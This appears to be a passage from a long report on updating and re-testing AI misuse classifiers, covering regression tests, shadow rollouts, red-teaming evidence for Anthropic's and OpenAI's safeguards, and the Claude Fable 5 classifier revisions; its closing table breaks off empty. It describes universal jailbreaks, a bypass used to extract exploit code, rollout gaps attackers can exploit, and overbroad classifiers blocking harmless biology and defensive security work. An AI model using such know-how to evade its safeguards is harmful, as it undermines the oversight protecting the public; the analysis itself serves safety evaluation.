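The gate's test set was too small to be reliable. Its 300 items included only about 50 harmful ones, so the standard error of recall was 3 to 7 points, about as large as the tolerance. Like Sangfor's gate, it accepted an update if the estimated drop in recall was within the tolerance. With a standard error of 5 points, an update that truly lowered recall by 8 points would still pass 27% of the time.

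Good versions can fail for the same reason. In one episode, the probes failed thirteen audits that used 3,720 labels, so Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier. This raised its recall by 6.3 points but pushed false positives over the limit in four of five training runs, until they refitted the probes. On a larger test of 2,820 items, the fine-tuned classifier with new probes passed in all five runs. But the original classifier passed that test too, even without probes, so the fine-tuning may have been unnecessary.

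In a test with several campaigns in a row, each update was judged against the last accepted one, so small losses could add up, as with the daily updates in the example safety case. Two of the five sequences ended with a campaign that raised no alarm. Nobody labels the traffic without an alarm, so the developer wouldn't know whether the classifier was missing that campaign.

The loop is useful mainly as a design, since the evidence comes from one classifier tested on simulated, single-exchange attacks in English. It also requires access to the classifier's internal activity, which customers of a moderation endpoint don't have.

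### Releasing the new version

The safest first step is a shadow deployment, in which the new version scores live traffic but the old one still makes the decisions. People can then review requests that the two versions classify differently before the change affects any user. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025.

A shadow deployment reveals false positives much better than misses. If 100 requests in a million are harmful and the new version misses 3% of them, there are only about three misses to find in a million requests. A shadow deployment also can't show how attackers would respond to the new version, because they only encounter the old one. A month of normal shadow results is therefore not proof of protection, since new attacks could still get through the new version.

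The developer next rolls out the new version gradually, starting with a small share of traffic and then increasing it. Increasing the share too quickly can cause the developer to miss a problem. If 1% of a million daily requests go to a version that blocks 0.1% of harmless traffic instead of 0.05%, the developer sees about ten blocks a day instead of five, which could be chance. At 10% of traffic, the difference between 100 and 50 blocks a day is clear.

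A rollout also creates a temporary weakness, because attackers can try both versions. In the earlier example, the old classifier missed 100 of 2,000 attacks and the new one missed 60, but 130 got past at least one of them. An attacker who could reach both would therefore succeed with 6.5% of the attacks, compared with 5% against the old version alone and 3% against the new one. Assigning requests to versions at random makes it easy to reach both, and a sign of this is a blocked request that succeeds when the same user repeats it. Keeping each account on one version helps, although someone with several accounts could still reach both.

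The log should record the classifier version, score, threshold and final outcome for each decision. If it records only the date, the developer can't tell which version made a decision when two were running. After an incident, the developer then can't determine which version let a harmful request through or which other requests to check.

The developer needs a rollback plan with triggers set in advance. A trigger could be a known jailbreak getting through, or the share of blocked traffic doubling or halving. Zhang and colleagues require the developer to keep the exact old version, so that it can stay in place if a new one fails its test. Sangfor retrains each version from the same base model, so it can discard a bad version without carrying its effects into the next one.

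To roll back a classifier, the developer has to restore its threshold and routing as well as the classifier file, and a probe also needs the main model it was built for. Restoring only the file is a common mistake. The restored system will then behave differently from its stored results, which a quick rerun of the persistent set would show. Even an exact rollback brings back the weakness that prompted the update. If that weakness is a jailbreak already in use, the developer may need to temporarily restrict access or run both versions together.

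## Carrying red-team results over to a new classifier, or repeating the red-teaming

After each classifier update, the developer has to decide whether the old red-team results still apply or whether to repeat the red-teaming, which can take weeks. In May 2025, Anthropic relied partly on red-teaming of earlier classifiers when it released new ones, but for the systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, it repeated the red-teaming with each new design.

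### The argument of May 2025

Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 cites red-teaming of two earlier systems. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the first, the prototype. According to Sharma and colleagues, nobody got more than six of the ten answers from it in full detail. The second was the system in the public challenge of February 2025, where four of the 339 people who got past the first question got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and their average was 50. People who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours to get the eighth.

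The 50-hour average excludes the participants who failed. All participants together spent about 3,700 hours, or about 925 hours for each of the four who finished.

Anthropic warned that the system it planned to release might be less robust than these results implied, because the production classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. To compare the two systems, it replayed attacks from its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. It kept only attacks that produced at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives. The earlier system blocked 93.1% of them and the release candidate blocked 98.3%.

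This comparison wasn't the only evidence. Internal and outside teams also attacked pre-release versions and found several jailbreaks, most of which produced much poorer answers than an unguarded model. But the comparison is the only link between the large red-teaming programmes and the new classifiers. It supports the new system only if all of these premises hold:

1. Skilled people needed a lot of effort to get past the old system.
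2. The comparison used that same old system.
3. The replayed attacks resemble those that people would try against the new system.
4. The new system had not learned those attacks in training.
5. A higher block rate on replayed attacks means that a universal jailbreak takes at least as long to find.
6. Nothing else that changed made attacks easier.

### Testing the premises

The red-team results support the claim about effort, at least for the people and questions involved. But Anthropic describes the old system, which scored 93.1%, as one that "withstood thousands of hours of red teaming" without a universal jailbreak. That description fits the prototype but not the system in the public challenge, which a participant broke with a universal jailbreak. The 33-hour figure and the 93.1% score therefore seem to come from different systems, and the comparison doesn't connect the release candidate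 to the 33 hours.

The choice of attacks also favours the new system. Suppose two equally strong classifiers each miss 2% of new attacks. Red-teamers test the old one and make more versions of whatever gets through, until 7% of their collected attacks get past it. If the new classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the old one's, it still misses only 2% of the collection. The old classifier would then catch 93% and the new one 98%, almost exactly Anthropic's figures, even though they are equally strong. Classifiers trained in similar ways share many mistakes, so part of Anthropic's improvement is probably genuine, but the replay can't show how much.

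A fairer test would have red-teamers attack the new classifier for as long as others attacked the old one, then replay both sets of attacks on both versions. If the new classifier is stronger, it should stop a larger share of the attacks aimed at it than the old classifier did of those aimed at the old version.

Training could have inflated the new score further. Anthropic had the bug-bounty attacks before it built the release candidate, and in its rapid-response experiment it trained on attacks from the same red-teaming programme. If it also trained the release candidate on the bug-bounty attacks, or on close variations, the 98.3% would partly measure how well the classifier had memorised them. But Anthropic points out that training against one category of jailbreak can improve the defence against entirely different ones, so some overlap wouldn't make the score worthless.

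Inferring red-teaming hours from block rates is the weakest step. The miss rate fell from 6.9% to 1.7%, a factor of four, but that doesn't mean a universal jailbreak would take four times as long to find. Cunningham and colleagues later tested two systems in which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities at almost the same rate per query, yet the average time to find one was shorter for the newer system, at 33 hours.

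Several other things also changed, including the subject of the questions. The public challenge asked about chemical weapons, while the tests of the release candidate mostly used biology questions. Results can differ widely between subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that getting past one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the difference to the effort companies put into protecting a few subjects.

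Anthropic also argued that successful jailbreaks tend to make the model's answers worse. In a trial with 24 novices, one group of eight used a guarded model and a known jailbreak to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. They did no better than a group with only internet search, while a group with an unguarded model did much better. But the trial tested only one jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues tried two others on Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that barely affected the model's performance. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. A weaker classifier might also let attackers disguise their requests less heavily, which would reduce the quality of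 the answers less.

### Two checks on the inference

Anthropic had made a similar inference a few months earlier. According to its February 2025 summary, an updated version of the classifiers was about as robust as the prototype in automated tests. The public challenge then tested the new kind of classifier, and a participant found a universal jailbreak within a week.

The single universal jailbreak is weak evidence that the challenge system was easier to break than the prototype. Red-teamers spent about 4,720 hours on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, and about 3,700 hours on the challenge system, where they found one. If both systems were equally hard to break, a single discovery would still fall in the challenge 44% of the time. But four people answered every question, all of them in the challenge, and that would happen only 3.7% of the time. The challenge system, with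 its automatic grader, was therefore probably easier to break. Finding no universal jailbreak also establishes little, because zero discoveries in 4,720 hours is compatible with a true rate of about one every 1,600 hours.

In a second, later check, Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed a system with separate input and output classifiers, the same basic design as in May 2025. Participants found four universal jailbreaks. They estimated that they needed 27 hours on average, compared with 50 hours for the four people who finished the public challenge. The system may not be the exact one that Anthropic released in May, and the questions and ways of measuring time differed. Still, the result provides no evidence that a better replay score had made attacks slower.

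### Repeating the work for each design

For each of its four systems, *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that get answers to at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The paper reports these per thousand queries. The table converts them to rates per million and adds a 95% range, which assumes that discoveries are independent. The last column shows the computation used by each system's classifiers, with the first system's set at 100.

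| System | Main model | Vulnerabilities and queries | Rate per million (95% range) | Traffic refused | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 (10–32) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 (1.1–32) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–21) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
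| Probe with external classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in computation is large and easy to measure, but the drop in vulnerabilities is much less certain because the ranges overlap almost completely. If the first and last systems had the same true vulnerability rate, a split at least this favourable to the last one would occur about 15% of the time. Pooling the three later systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce that much improvement over the first system only about 4.5% of the time. This is some evidence that classifiers which read the question and answer together are harder to beat, but there is very little evidence about which of the three is strongest.

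The rounds also differed in ways that no calculation can correct for. Before testing the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and let red-teamers practise on the old ones with the scoring guides. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Better preparation should lead to more discoveries and make the later systems look weaker than they are. Lower pay for partial successes could have the opposite effect, because people may not bother to report an attack that works on only six questions.

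Even the query counts depend on the classifier. Anthropic counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. With a classifier that blocks less, some genuine red-teamers could fall below that threshold and not be counted.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that changing the main model between the first two systems made little difference, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. This argument is reasonable for external classifiers but less convincing for the final system, whose probe reads the activations of the model it protects.

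Repeating the red-teaming was still worth the effort because it produced direct evidence about the new system. In an estimated 1,736 hours, red-teamers found no universal jailbreak and one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. New red-teaming can also reveal kinds of attack that a replay of earlier attacks would not include. Anthropic's further testing of separate input and output classifiers exposed two broad classes of attack that the classifiers handled badly, which led to the exchange classifier.

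However, another round of red-teaming is a poor way to prove that a new version is better than the last. To show reliably that a new system had half the first system's vulnerability rate, Anthropic would need roughly 1.9 million queries against each system, nearly three times the number in its largest round. Red-teaming after an update is useful in practice for finding serious gaps, but paired regression tests are better for comparing versions.

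Who does the red-teaming matters at least as much as how many hours they spend on it. Outside experts found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but the bounty participants did not. AISI tested GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in several rounds. OpenAI improved the system after each round, but AISI found universal jailbreaks in every one, often within hours. AISI could see the classifiers' verdicts and a safety model's reasoning, which a real attacker couldn't, so its times are not directly comparable with those of a public bounty. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar ones.

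In red-teaming GPT-5.6, OpenAI reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 10% to 0%. That replay shows that the fix worked on that attack, but AISI's repeated successes show that a system can pass many such checks and still have other gaps that an expert can find in an afternoon.

### A rule with three levels of testing

The amount of new testing should depend on how much the change could alter the earlier red-teaming results. The table gives the minimum testing for each kind of change.

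| Change | Minimum before release |
|---|---|
| Lower threshold, or an extra classifier that can only add blocks | Regression test |
| Routine retraining with the same design and policy, and no loss beyond the set margin | Regression test |
| Higher threshold, major retraining, smaller classifier of the same design, new fallback model, or updated main model behind a probe | Targeted red-teaming |
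| New architecture, rewritten policy, new kind of harm, removal of a layer, or a main model with more dangerous abilities | Full re-assessment by outsiders |

When several changes arrive together, the developer should use the strictest row that applies. A classifier that fails at one level also moves to the next. If a retrained classifier performs worse than the old one by more than the margin allows, and the developer still wants to release it, it needs targeted red-teaming. If that red-teaming finds a universal jailbreak, the developer needs to fix it and bring in outside testers.

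Routine retraining needs a further limit, because small losses can add up. The developer could run targeted red-teaming when more than 1% of the stored attacks that the last thoroughly red-teamed version blocked get past the new one, or after 30 days, whichever comes first. These numbers are only a starting point, and the developer should set them before seeing the results.

**Targeted red-teaming** concentrates on the part that changed. People who have already broken an earlier version are best suited to it because they don't have to learn the system from the beginning. They should know what changed, see the classifier's scores and start from jailbreaks that the developer has already fixed. Each person should have at least as much time as the fastest successful attack on the old version took. Five people with 33 hours each would spend 165 hours in total. If people of their skill would find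 a universal jailbreak once every 100 hours on average, they would still miss it about 19% of the time (e^(−1.65)), so a clean result is reassuring but far from conclusive.

In a **full re-assessment**, outsiders attack the complete system for as long as they would attack a new one, and the developer then decides again whether all the safeguards together are sufficient. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company helped testers at AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, by giving them early prototypes, unprotected versions of the model, classifier scores and details of known vulnerabilities. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model first and then adapt it to stronger safeguards.

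By this rule, the May 2025 release needed full re-assessment. Switching to smaller classifiers would by itself have required only targeted red-teaming, but Anthropic had also changed the policy's focus from chemical weapons to biology. Anthropic did have outsiders, including the two government institutes, test several versions before deployment. The rule would not have allowed it to count the 33 hours or the prototype's clean record as evidence about the new system.

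Outsiders also have to test the version that users will get. Before the launch of GPT-5.5, AISI found a universal jailbreak for its cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. According to OpenAI's system card, OpenAI then made several updates, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI did confirm that the final configuration blocked every serious jailbreak it had verified from other outside red-teamers. Replaying those jailbreaks was a good regression test, but it didn't show what AISI could have done against the updated system.

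For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI combined the two approaches. It replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attack programs.

Changes to the main model need the same attention. In August 2026 OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna with what it called the same set of safeguards as in July. Sol's safeguards include classifiers that read the model's activations, and OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model. An updated model described as having the same safeguards may therefore still have a new classifier, and a reader can only tell from the version numbers.

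### When a patch can't wait

Sometimes a universal jailbreak is already spreading, and even a week of targeted red-teaming would leave it open for too long. Using the known jailbreak takes no skill, while attackers would first have to find any new gap in the patch. Releasing the patch early and finishing the testing afterwards is therefore usually safer.

Anthropic's safety argument relies partly on changing classifiers quickly. In May 2025 it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It also estimated that it could often adjust a classifier within one to ten days, while a new kind of defence might take weeks or months. To stay within the expected limit, new jailbreaks could appear at most once every 50 to 100 days if each stayed available for ten days, or once every five to ten days if each was fixed in one day.

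The safest emergency patch is one that can only add blocks. The developer can lower the threshold, or run a narrow classifier for the new jailbreak beside the existing one. A developer that retrains the classifier instead can run the old and new versions together until the tests are done.

A few tests are quick enough to do before release even in an emergency. The developer should try the patch on the jailbreak and on reworded versions of it, replay the persistent attack set, check a sample of harmless traffic, and confirm that the full system stops flagged answers.

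The developer runs the remaining tests after release and must finish them by a set date. Two weeks is a reasonable limit if the harm takes weeks or months to prepare, as Anthropic assumes for the weapons it is most concerned about. The developer can use the first few days for a larger regression test and the rest for targeted red-teaming. If the harm could follow within days, two weeks is too long, and the developer should restrict access to the affected subject until the tests are done.

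The developer may rely on an untested patched version only until a fixed date. On that date, it accepts the patch as a normal version, replaces it or restricts access. It shouldn't just remove the patch, because that would reopen the jailbreak. Without a fixed date, a temporary patch can easily become permanent, and the next patch will then build on a classifier that nobody has red-teamed.

Some jailbreaks are too fundamental to fix with a patch. The government testers found one that encoded harmful conversations in a way Anthropic's classifiers couldn't detect. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of blocking the single example. A patch could still serve as a stopgap in such a case, but the restructured safeguards need a full re-assessment.

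### Bug bounties and classifier versions

A standing bug bounty can supply red-team evidence between formal tests. In May 2025 Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, depending on their quality. It calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. Anthropic considers bounties and expert teams complementary, because a bounty attracts many people with different ideas, while experts are better at finding subtle weaknesses.

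The results provide little information about the current classifier unless the developer separates them by version. The table shows a hypothetical bounty that ran while the developer released three versions of the classifier.

| Classifier version | Red-team queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600,000 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 350,000 | 2 | 5.7 |
| C (current) | 50,000 | 3 | 60 |
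| Total | 1,000,000 | 8 | 8 |

The total looks only slightly worse than the results for A and B, but version C, the current one, has more than ten times their rate of discovered vulnerabilities. If C were as strong as A and B, three or more discoveries in 50,000 queries would happen only about 0.3% of the time. Even if nobody had found a vulnerability in C, its rate could still be as high as 60 per million queries, because 50,000 queries are too few to rule that out.

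Frequent updates make the separation harder. Someone working in the evenings may need several weeks to finish a jailbreak that takes 33 hours, and a developer who retrains every few days could release half a dozen versions in that time. One solution is to keep the bounty on one version for two weeks at a time and replay every successful attack on the version in use. A jailbreak that works on both versions counts as a failure of both. If it works only on the older version, an update has stopped that exact attack, though a small variation might still succeed.

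If the only change was a lower threshold, red-teaming hours spent on the older version still count towards the new one, but after retraining the count has to start again at zero.

Few reports from a bounty may also mean that fewer people are trying. Participants lose interest, or find someone who will pay more for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic planned to track the number of active red-teamers and to watch for jailbreaks on sale elsewhere. For each classifier version, the developer should report how many people attacked it, for how long, and how many vulnerabilities they found.

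## How Claude Fable 5's classifiers changed between June and December 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. By September it had changed the classifiers for AI development, cybersecurity and biology. It published new test results, some of them detailed, with each change to the cyber classifiers. For the biology classifier, it announced how many fewer requests fell back to a weaker model, but not how many dangerous requests got through.

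Fable 5 depends on its classifiers more than most models do. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic considers Fable 5 safe for general release because of the extra classifiers around it.

### June 9: the evidence at launch

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and for work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

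The announcement also cites a bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, nearly all of that work targeted a different model.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
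| AISI | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack | One browser exploit and some simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of tasks |

The Opus 4.8 system had the same external classifier as Fable 5, and Anthropic trained its probe on the same data. But Anthropic acknowledges that the two configurations were not identical, because that probe read Opus 4.8's activations. The private bounty did target Fable 5, but its 2,000 submissions amount to only about 20 hours of work at the public bounty's pace of about 100 attempts an hour. Finding no jailbreak in 20 hours is compatible with a true rate of one every seven hours.

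Participants in the bounties also had no programmatic access to the model, which ruled out heavy automation, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. AISI's testers used automated methods and made faster progress. AISI warned that its results were interim and that the time its testers took was not a measure of how Fable 5 compared with other systems. AISI was still testing the model when Anthropic released it.

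Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Trajectory Labs had developed its browser attack against an earlier version of the safeguards, and needed five days to make it work against the launch version. This is a rare measure of how much an update can slow an attacker who already has a working method.

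Anthropic also argued that Fable 5 offered attackers no more cyber help than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired throughout tests of the model's hacking ability. On one benchmark, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody tried to hide the purpose of the work in these tests, so they measure how well the classifiers catch undisguised requests, but not how well they resist attack.

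The system card gives much less evidence for the biology classifiers than for the cyber ones, which have a section of jailbreak tests with no biology counterpart. Anthropic instead relied on blocking almost the entire subject of biology. It said it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, partly because well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research. It preferred to release the model early with classifiers that were too broad and narrow them later.

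Some users also thought the cyber classifiers were too broad. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that the system sent routine defensive work, including incident response and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8. These were one expert's initial tests, but they are consistent with Anthropic's description of the classifiers as stricter than ideal.

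Anthropic expected Fable 5's results on a broad set of harmful requests to go out of date and called them "a point-in-time snapshot as of early June 2026", because it updates classifiers on a different schedule from models.

### June 11: a safeguard becomes visible

The first change came two days later and affected the safeguard against using Fable 5 to build competing frontier models. According to the changelog Anthropic added to the system card, this safeguard now triggered a fallback to an Opus model, as the others did. Users of Anthropic's apps would therefore see a notice when it fired.

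The original version worked differently. Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models with that version but kept a discussion of the welfare concerns it had raised. This suggests that the original version changed the model's own behavior instead of passing the request to another model.

The changelog lists no new test of the revised safeguard. But the revision didn't change the cyber or biology classifiers, so the evidence about them from launch still applied.

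### June 12 to July 1: a bypass and a new cyber classifier

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

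Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. It found that eight other models, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. In its view, the method had only unblocked requests that were probably harmless and that the classifiers blocked as a safety margin.

This is a good argument about harm, since attackers gained nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, but it is less convincing as a defence of the classifiers, which had failed to stop something Anthropic meant them to stop. The launch tests didn't rule out such a failure because they had mostly measured whether attackers could complete offensive tasks or find a universal jailbreak, and the Amazon method did neither.

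Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour and restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. It reported that the new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers it didn't block were not detailed enough to help an attacker. In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts or say whether they included reworded versions of the technique. The figure is therefore evidence that the classifier worked against a known technique, but it is weak evidence about other attacks.

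The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests, but Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase. The launch figure, that 95% of sessions had no fallback, was therefore out of date.

The launch red-teaming still applied if the new classifier ran beside the old one and could only add blocks. If it replaced the old one, Anthropic would need to replay the launch attacks against it. The announcement calls the new classifier "improved", which sounds more like a replacement but doesn't confirm it.

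Testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could be the best evidence about the new version. Its researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported this under a heading that called the safeguards "US-approved". But Anthropic's one-sentence summary doesn't give the hours of testing, methods or findings, so readers can't tell whether CAISI found the new version stronger than the old one.

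After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft framework that scores the severity of a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic invited criticism of the draft and opened a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic also sorted cyber requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign groups, each with its own safeguard response. Both the severity scoring and the request groups affected how Anthropic reported its next round of tests.

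### August 7: a narrower biology classifier

By August, users were joking about how much the biology block covered. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one who complained that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Others reported that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and stopped their sessions mid-task.

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology would mostly reach Fable 5, but virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model.

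If almost every biology request fell back before the update, roughly 15% still would afterwards. The miss rate can't be inferred from a fall in blocks. In its announcement, Anthropic gave no miss rate and said only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. It also mentioned no outside attempt to get past the new version.

A miss rate would be especially useful because the classifier's task has become harder. The launch version mainly had to recognise that a request was about biology, whereas the new one has to separate everyday biology from dangerous research. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Continuing to block professional research in the riskiest fields reduces this problem, since an attacker who poses as a virologist will still get the weaker model, but one who can make the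 same request look like a student's question might get an answer from Fable 5.

Anthropic's August risk report is unlikely to fill the gap. It covers models and actions only up to July 15, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version of the model.

The weaker model that received blocked biology requests had also changed, from Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as less capable in biology than Fable 5, but the difference is small on at least one test, a virology test with images, where Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. On an older version of that test, Opus 5 scored slightly higher, 0.59 to 0.56. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

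One knowledge test isn't enough to assess Opus 5 as a fallback, because Anthropic built the broader biology classifiers mainly to address new weapons research, which demands much more than answering questions about viruses. Opus 5 presumably also has the older classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, since Anthropic has deployed them with all its recent frontier models. Still, the launch evidence about Opus 4.8 as a fallback doesn't cover Opus 5, and the August announcement gives no comparable figures for Opus 5.

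The cyber evidence from June and July was unaffected by the new biology classifier.

### September 1: Fable 5.1

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed the main model, the cyber classifiers and the policy they enforce, all on the same day. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

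Part of this reduction came from the new policy. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which mainly helps defenders, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. The 60% figure also includes a drop in false positives, which Anthropic reports for defensive work such as writing secure code and fixing known flaws.

The policy change also means that the July figure of over 99% can't serve as a baseline for Fable 5.1 until someone relabels the test items. Anthropic had trained the July classifier to block a method of getting Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, but two months later the policy allowed much of that behaviour. If someone repeated the Amazon test on Fable 5.1 and the classifier blocked less, that could be correct under the new rules.

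Anthropic published much more evidence for these classifiers than for the August revision. In a coverage test, they flagged nearly every harmful example across all categories. A second test, on real traffic, showed fewer blocks on defensive vulnerability searches than with Fable 5. However, that traffic came only from what Anthropic's monitoring probes had detected. If the probes miss the same disguised requests as the classifiers, the sample would contain too few of them to reveal the problem.

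Anthropic also repeated its automated attack. The new scores weren't comparable with the 5% reported in June because Anthropic had removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded the model that checks for cheating. It therefore reran the attack on Fable 5 alongside Fable 5.1 and found the two comparably robust. This is good practice, but the card doesn't identify which version of Fable 5's cyber classifiers Anthropic used, and a match with the June version would mean something different from a match with the July one.

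Three outside organisations tested Fable 5.1 as well:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. Its testers obtained a working exploit in four sessions, but only with a weaker model supplying the critical steps.
- 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan, which also runs Anthropic's bug bounty, used an automated attacker on 200 questions. It got useful answers to two, both of them dual-use.

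These results apply directly to the new model, unlike most of those from the launch bounty. But 74 hours is a small sample, and finding no universal jailbreak in that time is compatible with an average rate of one every 25 hours. Testing Fable 5.1 alone also can't show whether weaker models could do as well on the four exploits without its help. Anthropic expects that they could, but the card doesn't report a test of this.

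The card's section on cyber robustness doesn't include a new bounty round or any results from AISI, whose testing of Fable 5 was unfinished at launch. It reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5 or 5.1. Under Anthropic's framework, a jailbreak is that severe only if it is universal, is easy to find and use, and adds a lot of ability. A universal jailbreak that took experts a week to find might not qualify, so this claim is weaker than the launch claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

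Cyber requests that the classifiers blocked still went to Opus 4.8, even though Opus 5 was available, so the launch argument about the fallback continued to apply. On a test of building browser exploits, Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so switching the fallback to Opus 5 would have required a new argument.

Anthropic says it deployed Fable 5.1 with "the same biological safeguards" as Fable 5. By then Fable 5 had used two biology classifiers, one very broad and one much narrower. Axios repeats the 85% reduction in its report on Fable 5.1, which suggests that the new model has the August version. The card's contents again list no jailbreak test of that version.

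The model's own refusals became somewhat weaker. Without classifiers or a system prompt, Mythos 5 gave harmless responses to 97.1% of harmful requests across 16 policy areas, compared with 94.7% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored lower than Opus 5 mostly because of questions about illegal drugs, but it also did worse in long conversations about biological weapons. The instructions in Anthropic's chat app improved those results. Programmers who use the model without such instructions depend more on the biology classifier, which has the least published evidence of the classifiers.

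### November: Fable 5.2 and the release pause

Anthropic replaced the main model again on November 9, this time with Fable 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable's cyber and biology safeguards as strong and invites organisations with legitimate needs to apply for access to Mythos. The September test results may not hold for Fable 5.2. A probe that worked on Fable 5.1 has to be retested on the new model's activations, and attackers who get past the safeguards would reach a more capable model.

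In an essay of November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently" paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which delayed some launches. Anthropic had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

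The standard shows that a safety argument can fail even if the classifiers don't change. A miss rate that is acceptable for one model may be too high for a more capable one, because each miss gives an attacker more help. The standard applies to models more capable than Fable 5.2, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic considered Fable 5.2's classifiers inadequate.

### Published evidence for each revision

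In this table, "not published" means that the announcement or system card for a revision contains no result for that test, though Anthropic or an outside tester may still have run it. "Not done" appears only where the published record shows that the test was not run.

| Revision | Published evidence | Earlier evidence that still applied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
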